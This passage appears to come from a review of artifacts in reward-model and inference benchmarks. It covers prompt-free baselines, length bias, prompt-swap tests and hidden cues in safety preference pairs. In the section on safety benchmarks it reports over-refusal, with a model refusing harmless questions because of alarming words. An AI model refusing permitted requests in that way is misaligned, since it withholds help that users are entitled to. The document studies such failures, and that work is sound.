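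Which items look faulty also depends on how a model answers them without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three strong models answer without the question and considers how they reach their answers. Models given the full question did slightly worse on the items it flagged for shortcuts, but much better on the items that models simply got right without the question. Deleting every item that models can answer without the question would therefore remove many that are merely easy.

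Full responses usually contain more clues to the prompt than short answer options do. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to read a response and predict its prompt's embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt's meaning. They used the distance between the predicted and real embeddings to measure how far off topic the response was. On pairs from HH-RLHF and RewardBench 2, this measure picked the chosen response over the rejected one only about half the time, which makes sense because both responses answer the same prompt. Recovering the prompt only helps a judge who can also tell a good answer from a bad one.

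The measure also favoured the chosen response over a version that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in a different style, up to 87.7% of the time. A decoder that ignored style completely would score the two versions about equally and pick between them at random, so either the rewriting changed some of the content or the decoder reacts to style. Lu and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the decoder filters out style.

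In safety pairs, recovering the prompt would be enough to decide which response is better. A refusal contains little information about the request, and Lu and colleagues found that refusals can look off topic for this reason. But the compliant response in the pair often makes clear what the user wanted. A classifier that reads both responses can infer that the request was dangerous and prefer the refusal for that reason, whereas a rule that looks for "I'm sorry" cannot.

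### The highest score possible without the prompt

Let p be the probability that people prefer the first response, given only the text of the two responses. The best strategy is to pick whichever response is more likely to win, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Averaged over all pairs, the best possible prompt-free accuracy is

A_free = E[max(p, 1 − p)].

Let q be the same probability given the prompt as well. The best possible full-input accuracy is

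A_full = E[max(q, 1 − q)].

For any two responses, p is the average of q over the prompts that could have produced them, weighted by how likely each prompt is given the responses. A_full is never lower than A_free, because a judge who has the prompt can ignore it. The two are equal when no plausible prompt would change which response is more likely to win.

Two invented cases show how far apart the ceilings can be. In both, two prompts are equally likely given the responses.

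| Chance that people prefer the longer response under prompt A | Under prompt B | Ceiling without the prompt | Ceiling with the prompt | Information the prompt adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 55% | 85% | 0.397 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75% | 75% | 0.010 bits |

In the first case, p is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55, so the best guess without the prompt is the longer response, which wins 55% of the time. A judge that sees the prompt picks the longer response under prompt A and the shorter one under prompt B, and is right 90% and 80% of the time, or 85% on average.

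In the second case, the longer response is the better bet under both prompts, so the best possible accuracy is 75% with or without the prompt. A tester who found that a prompt-free baseline matched the best possible full-input model might conclude that the pairs were broken, even though every label records a real preference. The prompt still adds a little information, because a judge who sees it should be 80% or 70% confident instead of 75%.

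The first ceiling rises if the responses contain clues to the prompt. Suppose the wording in the first case lets a judge identify the prompt 90% of the time. When the wording suggests prompt A, p is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. When it suggests prompt B, p is 0.27, so the shorter response wins 73% of the time. The ceiling for a judge who sees only the responses is then 78%, compared with 55% if there were no clues and 85% if the judge saw the prompt.

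Nobody observes these ceilings directly, but the held-out accuracy of a trained baseline gives an approximate lower bound on A_free, which a stronger baseline might raise. The formula also doesn't depend on where p came from. If a benchmark's makers had told a model to keep the rejected responses short, p could also be 0.75, and the ceiling would be the same as for honest labels.

### Is a preference for length a bias?

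This question matters most for length, since the longer response wins somewhat more than half the time on most datasets where anyone has measured it. Many researchers treat this as a bias to remove. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of a reward model trained on HH-RLHF against the lengths of 4,000 responses and found a strong correlation. It argued that this contradicts what people intend, because length alone should not determine whether a response is helpful or harmless. Few people would disagree, but a correlation does not show that length alone determines the score.

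Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to remove length bias in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained an ordinary reward model, fitted a small network to predict its score from length alone, and continued training the reward model so that its scores stopped tracking that prediction. The chosen response was longer in 58% of their HH-RLHF test pairs. For a model built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on those pairs and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the chosen response was shorter. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%.

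Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model gave up a shortcut. However, if people pick the longer response 58% of the time, a judge who is otherwise undecided should lean towards it, and will then do better on the pairs where people preferred the longer one. Even the best possible predictor would show this imbalance, so it is not in itself a sign of bias.

Their results after training language models are better evidence for removing length. A model trained on labels from the corrected reward model wrote shorter answers than one trained on labels from the original (757 characters on average, against 1,089). Without adjustment for length, GPT-4 preferred the first model's answers to fixed reference answers 67.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the second model's. Much of the extra length therefore seems to have been padding, at least as judged by GPT-4.

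Zhao and colleagues concede in their limitations section that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for length explicitly. They leave open whether human preferences are independent of length. Their fitted curve is compatible with a preference for detail, since the reward model's score rises steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattens. That shape would be expected if the first words of an answer add content and later ones mostly add padding, although the curve describes a reward model and not people.

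In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) call it an error to assume that people always prefer longer responses, but they also say that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length. Their own correction depends on the prompt. If they are right, length often helps under one prompt and hurts under another, as in the first invented case above.

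Penalising length can also do damage. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter but more confident, and accuracy fell on the open trivia questions of TriviaQA, though not on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They conclude that training shifted from one feature the reward model rewarded to another. The penalty may have cut useful caveats along with the padding. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

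Much of the disagreement comes from using "length" to mean both the number of words and the amount of useful detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) holds that extra words alone should not make a reward model prefer an incorrect response, but it does not require reward models to ignore length altogether. The paper tests this with mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. It finds that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalise verbosity.

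That standard works for mathematics because one can lengthen a solution without changing whether it is correct. It is much harder to apply to advice or essays, where a longer answer usually contains more content. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the true quality of a response does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. If the list omits "useful detail", length stands in for it and counts as relevant. They also note that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features are spurious, so a length rule's score cannot either.

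### Tests that separate artifacts from quality

Four kinds of extra evidence can help to show what a baseline's score comes from.

| Test | Sign of an artifact | Sign of real quality | Has anyone run it on preference pairs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite both responses in one style | The baseline falls towards chance | The baseline keeps its accuracy | Only in related forms |
| Use pairs from one generator | The baseline falls much further than a full-input model | Both fall by similar amounts | Yes, with surface features |
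| Have people judge without the prompt | People score far below the baseline | People score about the same | Apparently not |
| Test on pairs built in another way | The baseline falls to chance or below | The baseline keeps much of its accuracy | Apparently not with a response-only classifier |

For the rewriting test, a language model restates each response in the same tone, layout and approximate length, without seeing the prompt, the label or the other response. A capable model may also fix arithmetic errors. The baseline then loses a legitimate cue, and its drop in accuracy can look like evidence of an artifact. People should therefore check, with the prompt in view, that the same response still wins after rewriting.

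Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs that come close, since GPT-4o rewrote both responses, but they wanted the two to differ in one feature, and the judges saw the query. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* describes pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. These would suit a prompt-free baseline well, although they were made to train reward models.

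When one model writes both responses under the same instructions, the habits that distinguish one model from another can't separate them. The best available result is 54.8% on same-model pairs from PRISM, which suggests that little is left that simple features can detect. Such pairs also tend to be closer in quality, so the baseline's drop should be compared with a full-input model's drop on the same pairs.

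Human judges who do not see the prompt would give the most direct measure of how much quality is visible in the responses. If a baseline scored 70% and careful readers scored 58%, the remaining 12 points would probably come from regularities that people do not notice or do not value. For code or mathematics, the readers would have to be experts, because a model may spot a real error that a layperson would miss. Equal scores would be less conclusive, since readers may also favour longer answers out of habit. Asking readers to guess the prompt and explain their choices would help to distinguish judgments of quality from habit. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid participants one dollar per judgment and collected three judgments per pair, so 400 pairs would cost $1,200 at the same rate, before the recruitment platform's fees.

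A baseline that had learned to look for RewardBench's boxed answers would fail on pairs built another way, while one that had learned to spot arithmetic errors would still do fairly well. The new pairs should reverse the suspected cue, in case both datasets share it. If the suspected cue is length, RewardBench 2's Focus subset would work.

*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a sharper test from human preferences in Arena-140K. It keeps only pairs in which the losing response is at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and has at least as much formatting. A rule that always picks the longer response therefore scores 0%. If a response-only classifier trained on other data still scored above 50% on these pairs, it would have to be using something besides length. A low score would prove less, because the selection keeps pairs where a judge carelessly picked the shorter response and drops all those where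 the longer one deservedly won.

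## Do trained reward models ignore the prompt themselves?

A high score for a prompt-free baseline shows that a reward model could do well on the same pairs without using the prompt. The reward model still receives the prompt, though, and may use it. To find out, testers have to change the prompt, keep the responses the same, and check whether the model's scores change.

A reward model's scores can react to the prompt even if the prompt never affects which response it prefers. Suppose its scores have the form

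r(x, y) = c(x) + s(y),

where c depends only on the prompt x and s only on the response y. A new prompt then changes every score, possibly by a lot, but the gap between two responses to it is always s(y₁) − s(y₂). Such a model ranks pairs exactly as a prompt-free baseline would. For ranking purposes, then, a reward model ignores the prompt if the gap between two responses stays the same whatever the prompt is.

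### Edited premises in language inference

The hypothesis-only results of 2018 led many researchers to suspect that ordinary inference models had also learned to skip the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa on SNLI and δ-SNLI. δ-SNLI adds a sentence to each SNLI pair, and the model has to decide whether that sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the full input. On δ-SNLI, it scored 65% from the added sentence alone and 82% with the full input.

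They then edited the context by hand until the correct label changed. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis contradicts it by having her ride the ox in a desert. The edited premise puts her on the ox's back in the Sahara, so it now entails the same hypothesis. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give both versions the same label and get the second one wrong.

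The test had 600 edited items, 300 from each dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger chose the items to edit from those that either the partial-input model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since those were the most likely to contain artifacts. One researcher made the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial.

With no further training, RoBERTa gave the new label to about 73% of the edited SNLI items and 75% of the δ-SNLI items. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, but only 42% for neutral changed to entailment. There are only 50 items of each kind, so the true figure could be from 28% to 56%, which is still below the other five scores. The model may have given more weight to the added details typical of neutral hypotheses than to the new premise. The bag-of-words model,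 which also saw the edited premises, scored only 16% on the SNLI items, so the edits had not introduced obvious giveaway words.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". A high baseline score shows that a full-input model might be ignoring the context, but not that it is. How far this applies to reward models depends on how much the prompt helps them in training. In SNLI, the premise raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 21 points, so training strongly favored using it. Training favors using the prompt less strongly on preference data where a model can get most of its accuracy from the responses alone.

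### Why pairwise training does not require the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the usual training method gives reward models little reason to use the prompt. Bradley–Terry training widens the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. Because there are so many possible responses, different pairs usually contain different ones. The data therefore rarely show the same response winning under one prompt and losing under another, so a model can reduce its training loss by learning a score for each response alone.

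The argument shows only that training can produce a reward model that ignores the prompt. A model that learned when the prompt matters would do better on new pairs, and ordinary training may well produce one.

Mao and colleagues took response pairs from two datasets that QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, had been trained on. They used the model to rescore each pair under other prompts drawn at random. The score gaps between the two responses stayed centred on their original values.

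A gap that remains under a random prompt looks bad for the model, because both responses are then usually off topic and neither is much use. *RRM* trains on such pairs as ties, so it would aim for a gap near zero. But some of the gap may reflect flaws that count against a response under any prompt. The pairs also came from the model's own training data, so training had already pushed the scores of those responses apart. A model that had partly memorised which response won would keep the gap under any prompt, even if it used the prompt on new text.

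### Splitting the gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues measure how much of a preference depends on the prompt by splitting the gap Δ(x) between responses y₁ and y₂ under prompt x into two parts. One part, d, stays the same under every prompt. The remainder, Δ(x) − d, is the prompt-related part.

The obvious choice for d is the average of Δ(x) over prompts, but a single extreme gap can dominate an average. Mao and colleagues instead define d by the condition

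average over x of σ(Δ(x) − d) = 1/2,

where σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability. With d subtracted, the model on average favours neither response. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so there is exactly one solution, which a binary search can find.

Suppose the gaps under four equally likely prompts are 10, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 1.75, which would make y₁ the general favourite even though the model scores y₂ higher under three of the four prompts. To satisfy the condition, the four values of σ(gap − d) must add up to 2. The first is almost exactly 1, so the other three must each be about one third. Since σ(−0.69) is about one third, −1 − d is about −0.69 and d is about −0.31. The prompt-free part, d, therefore slightly favours y₂, and the prompt-related parts are about 10.31, −0.69, −0.69 and −0.69.

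The sign of d shows which response someone would pick if they trusted the reward model but did not know the prompt. It is negative exactly when the model's average probability of preferring y₁ (here, 0.45) is below one half.

The weights on the prompts also matter. Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely it is given the two responses, which they estimate by sampling prompts from the dataset and reweighting them. If the responses make their own prompt obvious, that prompt gets almost all the weight. With a weight of 97% on the first prompt in the example and 1% on each of the others, d becomes 9.94, nearly the whole original gap of 10. The method would then count the preference as prompt-free even if the model had used the prompt. A large d therefore does not prove that the model ignored the prompt, because d can include whatever the responses reveal about the prompt.

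### Training on the pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues use d to choose training pairs. At each step they compute d for a batch of pairs and train only on those with small values. The rest go back into the pool and may be used later. They reason that pairs with a large d are already easy to separate without the prompt, and that more training on them would reinforce the model's tendency to separate pairs this way.

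The first tests used two altered versions of SHP, the set of Reddit comments. In one, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. The other mixed original pairs with altered copies, in which the labels were swapped and an instruction was added to the prompt. If the originally chosen response was longer, the instruction was "Give a response that is as short as possible". Otherwise, it asked for the longest possible response. The same response could therefore win under one prompt and lose under another, which ordinary preference data don't show.

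The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. The Chat Hard section contains the misleading LLMBar pairs, including those in which the rejected response answers a different prompt.

| Training data | Base model | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP, longer response chosen in 80% | Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
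| | | Prioritised | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| SHP with conflicting length instructions | Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| | | Prioritised | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Unaltered SHP | Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 91 | 39 | 46 | 75 | 63 |
| | | Prioritised | 95 | 46 | 61 | 88 | 72 |
| Unaltered SHP | Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 84 | 33 | 45 | 59 | 55 |
| | | Prioritised | 90 | 39 | 52 | 74 | 64 |

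On the length-biased data, ordinary training quickly raised d for pairs with a longer chosen response and lowered it for the others, so the model was learning a length rule. On the conflicting data, the prompt-free part came to dominate the gap and strongly favoured the responses that had lost in the original data. Training on examples whose preferred response changed with the prompt was therefore not enough to make this small model use the prompt properly. Prioritised training brought accuracy back to 51.6%, close to the 52.0% the same base model reached on the original data alone.

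Prioritised training raised the average by 5 to 9 points in every comparison, and on the two larger models it also beat *RRM*, which averaged 67% and 58%. It is less clear that the gains came from using the prompt. If they had, Chat Hard should have improved a lot, but it gained between 1 and 7 points and every model stayed below chance there. The largest gains were on Safety and Reasoning. Some of the improvement may have come from spending more training on pairs the model found hard. The 1B models also scored close to chance, so their scores are weak evidence of how a good reward model behaves.

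### Taking the question out of mathematics problems

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems, either as a whole (outcome reward models) or step by step (process reward models). These models learn from labels that mark a single solution or step as right or wrong, so the argument about pairwise training does not apply to them directly.

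Xu and colleagues removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or randomly changed its numbers, then measured how far the scores moved. Removing the question generally moved them least and changing the numbers moved them most, particularly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They also ranked between 4 and 32 solutions to each question by score. Removing the question changed this ranking less than replacing the question or cutting the first half of each solution did.

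They conclude that the models mainly score solutions on coherence and completeness, and that researchers have overstated how much the models rely on understanding the problem. They test the practical consequences mainly with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks one, and they measure how often the pick is correct.

With Qwen2.5-Math 7B writing the solutions, a single attempt was right 64.4% of the time, averaged over four test sets. Choosing among 16 attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 66.5% when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it was not. That difference is small, but so was the whole gain from selection, at about 2 points. On MATH500, one of the four sets, the standard error of an accuracy near 85% is 1.6 points. When choosing among eight solutions there, the reward model did better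 without the question (86.4%) than with it (84.6%), which is presumably noise. This comparison has too little power to tell a reward model that uses the question from one that does not.

A second experiment, with a much weaker model writing the solutions (Llama 3.2 1B), leaves more room for differences:

| Selection method | Outcome reward model (%) | Process reward model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
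| Single solution, no selection | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Best of 8, correct question shown | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Best of 8, question removed | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Best of 8, wrong question shown | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the two reward models kept 71% and 77% of the gain from selection. With the wrong question, they did slightly worse than no selection. A model that ignored the question would have done equally well with the right question, the wrong one, or none, so these models clearly respond to it. About a quarter of the gain depended on having the question.

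It is not surprising that they kept the other three quarters, since a solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and shows what is being calculated, which reveals much of the question. Xu and colleagues have good evidence that consistency between question and solution matters, but their claim that reward models rely little on the question is too strong.

### Wrong prompts and generic prompts

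The most detailed of these tests is part of a study of how to select training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used reward models to pick the best responses from a pool covering many prompts. As a diagnostic, they also rescored each response under several substitute prompts:

- four other prompts drawn at random from the dataset
- the four most similar prompts in the dataset, by wording or by meaning
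- three prompts on a related task that asked for something else, written by a language model
- a generic prompt that could go with any response, such as "Please respond.", "Write something." or an empty prompt

The main comparison covers six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. The responses come from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which people rated model responses for helpfulness.

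On HelpSteer2, replacing a response's prompt with a random one lowered its score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher under their own prompt than under all four random ones, compared with 20% by chance. The related-task prompts lowered scores by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations. When the substitute was a sub-question of the original prompt, 69% to 79% of responses still scored higher under the original.

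Some prompts might get high scores whatever the response is. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same canned reply, which thanked the user for the question and promised to help. The original prompt then beat the random ones only as often as chance would predict, so the penalty must come from the mismatch between the response and the prompt.

This rules out the form c(x) + s(y), because under that form random swaps would raise scores as much as they lowered them on average. It does not show that the prompt affects which response in a pair scores higher. Suppose a reward model gives a large bonus to any on-topic response. Both responses in an ordinary pair answer the same prompt, so they both get the bonus and it cancels out. If they score 5 and 3 under their own prompt and −1 and −3 under a random one, each loses 6 points but the gap stays at 2. A model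 can therefore detect a wrong prompt almost perfectly and still rank ordinary pairs as a prompt-free baseline would.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also provide some evidence on ranking. They used regressions to estimate how much a reward model's score rises with human rating among responses to the same prompt. A slope of 0.4 means that the score rises by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of human rating, and a slope of zero means that it does not follow the raters' preferences among those responses. The table gives results on HelpSteer, which has four responses to each prompt.

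| Reward model | Learned from | Penalty for a random wrong prompt (SD) | Slope, own prompt | Slope, generic prompt | Slope, random wrong prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 reward model | Pairs | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
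| URM | Ratings | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

With a generic prompt, three of the models no longer favoured the HelpSteer responses that people had rated higher, and the other three kept less than half of their original slope. This suggests that the models would rank HelpSteer responses much less accurately without the prompt, although the slopes do not measure pair accuracy. The drop was smaller on HelpSteer2, where all six slopes stayed positive under the generic prompt, between 0.07 and 0.23.

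The Tulu 3 reward model comes closest to prompt-free ranking. It had the smallest penalty for a wrong prompt on both datasets. Under the generic prompt, its slope fell only from 0.30 to 0.23 on HelpSteer2, but by more than half on HelpSteer.

*Poolwise* also partly tests the claim about pairwise training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same HelpSteer2 data with different objectives. At 1.7 billion parameters, swapping in a random wrong prompt lowered scores by about 2.8 standard deviations for models trained to predict ratings and 2.0 for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. This fits the view that pairwise training pushes a model less strongly to match responses to prompts. However, Bradley–Terry scores can shift freely from prompt to prompt, which can widen their spread and make the same drop look smaller in standard deviations. The pairwise models still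 reacted strongly to the wrong prompt, as did both Skywork models.

### Why the swap tests disagree

The results conflict most directly on how a random prompt affects rankings. Mao and colleagues found that QRM-Llama3-8B's gaps stayed centred on their original values. In *Poolwise*, the link between scores and human ratings weakened by at least half in all six models and reversed in three. In the mathematics experiment with the weaker generator, giving the reward models the wrong question made them useless for selection.

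One likely reason is that Mao and colleagues tested the model on its own training data. Some of the *Poolwise* results also suggest that training exposure matters. Of the three models that kept a positive slope on HelpSteer under random prompts, ArmoRM and DPA both list HelpSteer among their training data. Their slopes under random prompts were 0.19 and 0.26 on HelpSteer, but 0.10 and 0.06 on HelpSteer2, which neither lists. Either memorising the responses or learning the habits of HelpSteer's raters would explain this. But the Tulu 3 model kept a slope of 0.13 without having trained on HelpSteer, so training exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

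The result of a swap test probably also depends on the kind of pair. When the prompt changes, a reward model should still prefer a response over a visibly careless one, but it should lose a preference based on how well the responses answered the original question. The same reward model can therefore give opposite results on two sets of pairs, so a swap test is hard to interpret without knowing how much the responses differ in quality that can be judged without the prompt.

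The studies' findings are more alike than their titles suggest. Srikanth and Rudinger, Xu and colleagues, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski all found that models react when the context conflicts with the text they are judging. Most of the reward models also kept some ability to rank responses without the right prompt. The results differ mainly in how much of that ability remained, from nearly all of it in QRM-Llama3-8B to none in three of the *Poolwise* models on HelpSteer.

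### What odd prompts do to the scores

A blank prompt removes information, but it is also an input that a reward model has probably seldom or never seen in training. If accuracy falls, the model may have needed the missing information, or it may just be handling an unfamiliar input badly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that their generic prompt may have this problem. They also show that the scores are sensitive to format. When they left out the end-of-text marker but kept the words of the prompt and response the same, the penalty for a random wrong prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use the marker.

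Results from blank prompts are therefore easier to interpret when accuracy does not fall. If a model ranks pairs just as well with a blank prompt, it did not need the prompt for those pairs, though it may have inferred the prompt from the responses. A fall in accuracy does not show how much the model relied on the prompt.

Swapped prompts are ordinary text, but they mislead the model as well as removing the right prompt. A response that answers its own question closely may be full of details irrelevant to other questions, while a vague response fits many questions equally well. That could explain why three of the *Poolwise* models gave slightly lower scores to the better-rated responses under random prompts. Generic prompts have a similar problem, since the best reply to "Write something." may well differ from the best reply to the original request.

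Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises avoid most of these problems, because each is an ordinary sentence that a person could have written for the dataset, and the right answer after the edit is known.

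## What can a prompt-free baseline at chance fail to detect?

A prompt-free baseline that scores 50% has found no usable cue in the responses, but it may have missed one. The test pairs may also contain cues that appear only when a model compares a response with its prompt, and a model that sees both could use them without judging how good the answer is.

### Labels split across two parts

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed how a partial-input baseline at chance can miss an artifact by building two deliberately broken versions of SNLI. For the first, they copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only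 model sees the same sentence with three labels and can only guess, while a full-input model can get every label right by copying the premise.

A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so the second version hides the label in both parts. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The combination determines the label:

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
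| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. A full-input model can learn the nine combinations and score 100% without understanding the sentences. The hypotheses still contain the words that tend to give away the label in SNLI, so Feng and colleagues also describe a dataset with only the nine combinations, on which hypothesis-only and premise-only models both stay at chance.

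They then looked for a cue of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier got 70.10% of items right from the hypothesis alone and 88.28% from the full input. When they added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis-only model's input, it got 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which the usual method would label "hard".

In one of those items, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment. When the word "camera" from the premise was added, the model correctly predicted contradiction, and the most similar training examples were other contradictions in which a child smiles or looks happy near a camera. Presumably the model had learned that people facing a camera in photos are rarely crying, which would mislead it about a photo of a child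 who is crying.

Feng and colleagues call the extra noun an artifact because it looks useless to a person. That reasoning is less convincing for their other example, where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys." The premise mentions a toy train, so the noun is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Some of the 15% may therefore reflect partial use of the premise.

The problem also affects datasets filtered with simple baselines. SWAG is a multiple-choice test of everyday situations whose answers were selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that such a filter may make a dataset only hard enough to fool the classifiers used to build it.

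### Refusals that win under one prompt and lose under another

Preference pairs can hide a cue in the same way. Suppose half the prompts in a safety benchmark are dangerous and the refusal wins, while the other half are harmless and the compliant answer wins. Suppose also that every dangerous prompt, and no harmless one, contains a word such as "bomb".

| Rule | Dangerous prompts | Harmless prompts | All pairs |
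| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pick the refusal | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick the refusal if the prompt contains a listed word, otherwise pick the compliant answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second rule does not depend on whether a request is dangerous. A reward model that had learned it would also score 100% and would appear to have good judgment.

Refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones is the right policy. *WildReward* (2026), which builds training data for reward models from real conversations, has a language model apply this policy by checking whether a response is a refusal and, if so, whether the user's request was harmful. The artifact arises only when a simpler method than judging the request, such as matching against a word list, gives the same answers.

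The 50% applies only to the refusal detector. A response-only classifier could rank every pair correctly without the prompt by scoring harmful instructions lowest, refusals in the middle and harmless answers highest. A surface-feature baseline at chance therefore does not remove the need to run a stronger one.

### Do real safety benchmarks have this form?

In RewardBench's Safety section, the refusal wins in 490 pairs and loses in the other 250. The section score weights every pair equally, so always picking the refusal gets 66%, which would alert a tester. Removing 240 of the pairs in which the refusal wins would lower that score to exactly 50% but leave the refusal cue in place.

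*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same design, with 284 pairs that call for a refusal and 157 that call for an answer. Its responses come from different sources, which would give a response-only classifier an extra clue. GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, GPT-4o with an over-cautious system prompt wrote the rejected refusals, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected harmful answers.

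A word list would do badly on some of these prompts. The harmless ones in both benchmarks come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by minimal edits. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe questions outright, including 24 of 25 that put alarming words in a safe context such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

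Only 154 of RewardBench's 490 should-refuse pairs come from XSTest. A rule that recognised XSTest's short questions, picked the compliant answer for those and picked the refusal everywhere else would be right on 586 of 740 pairs (79%), using only the prompt's source dataset and no information about whether the request was dangerous.

RewardBench also used one stock refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," whenever no model had refused a harmless XSTest question. Röttger and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals took that form, and GPT-4 was one source of responses for both XSTest subsets. The same sentence may therefore be the preferred response in one pair and the rejected response in another, in which case a response-only classifier can use only the compliant answer to distinguish the pairs.

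RewardBench 2's Safety subset does not reverse the labels, with some exceptions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes one item in which the chosen response and the top rejected response both give a copycat burger sauce recipe, and another in which the chosen response refuses a harmless request for *Game of Thrones* fan fiction on copyright grounds.

Testers can also reveal the prompt's category by accident. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives its language-model judges different instructions for each XSTest subset. One set penalises any compliance, and the other penalises unnecessary refusals. The judge therefore doesn't have to work out whether the request is dangerous, which is the hard part of these pairs.

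### Repeating the prompt's words

A cue can also lie in the word overlap between the prompt and the response. The chosen response might usually repeat more of the prompt's words than the rejected one, perhaps because a weaker model wrote the rejected responses and tended to drift off topic. The two responses may have the same length, tone and layout, and a baseline can't measure the overlap without the prompt.

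SNLI has a cue that a baseline without the premise can't detect. A hypothesis made entirely of words from its premise is entailed about 96% of the time, going by the shares that Gururangan and colleagues reported. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) studies the equivalent in multiple-choice reading tests, where the shortcut is to pick the option with the highest share of its words in the passage and question.

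Nobody seems to have published a word-overlap baseline for preference pairs, and the related evidence is mixed. Similarity to the prompt helped predict people's ratings in Chen and colleagues' study of PRISM, but Lu and colleagues' off-topic measure did no better than chance on ordinary pairs. On HH-RLHF, adding similarity to the prompt raised the pair accuracy of Oprea and Bâra's reward model from 72% to 77%. This gain is as hard to explain as the others they report.

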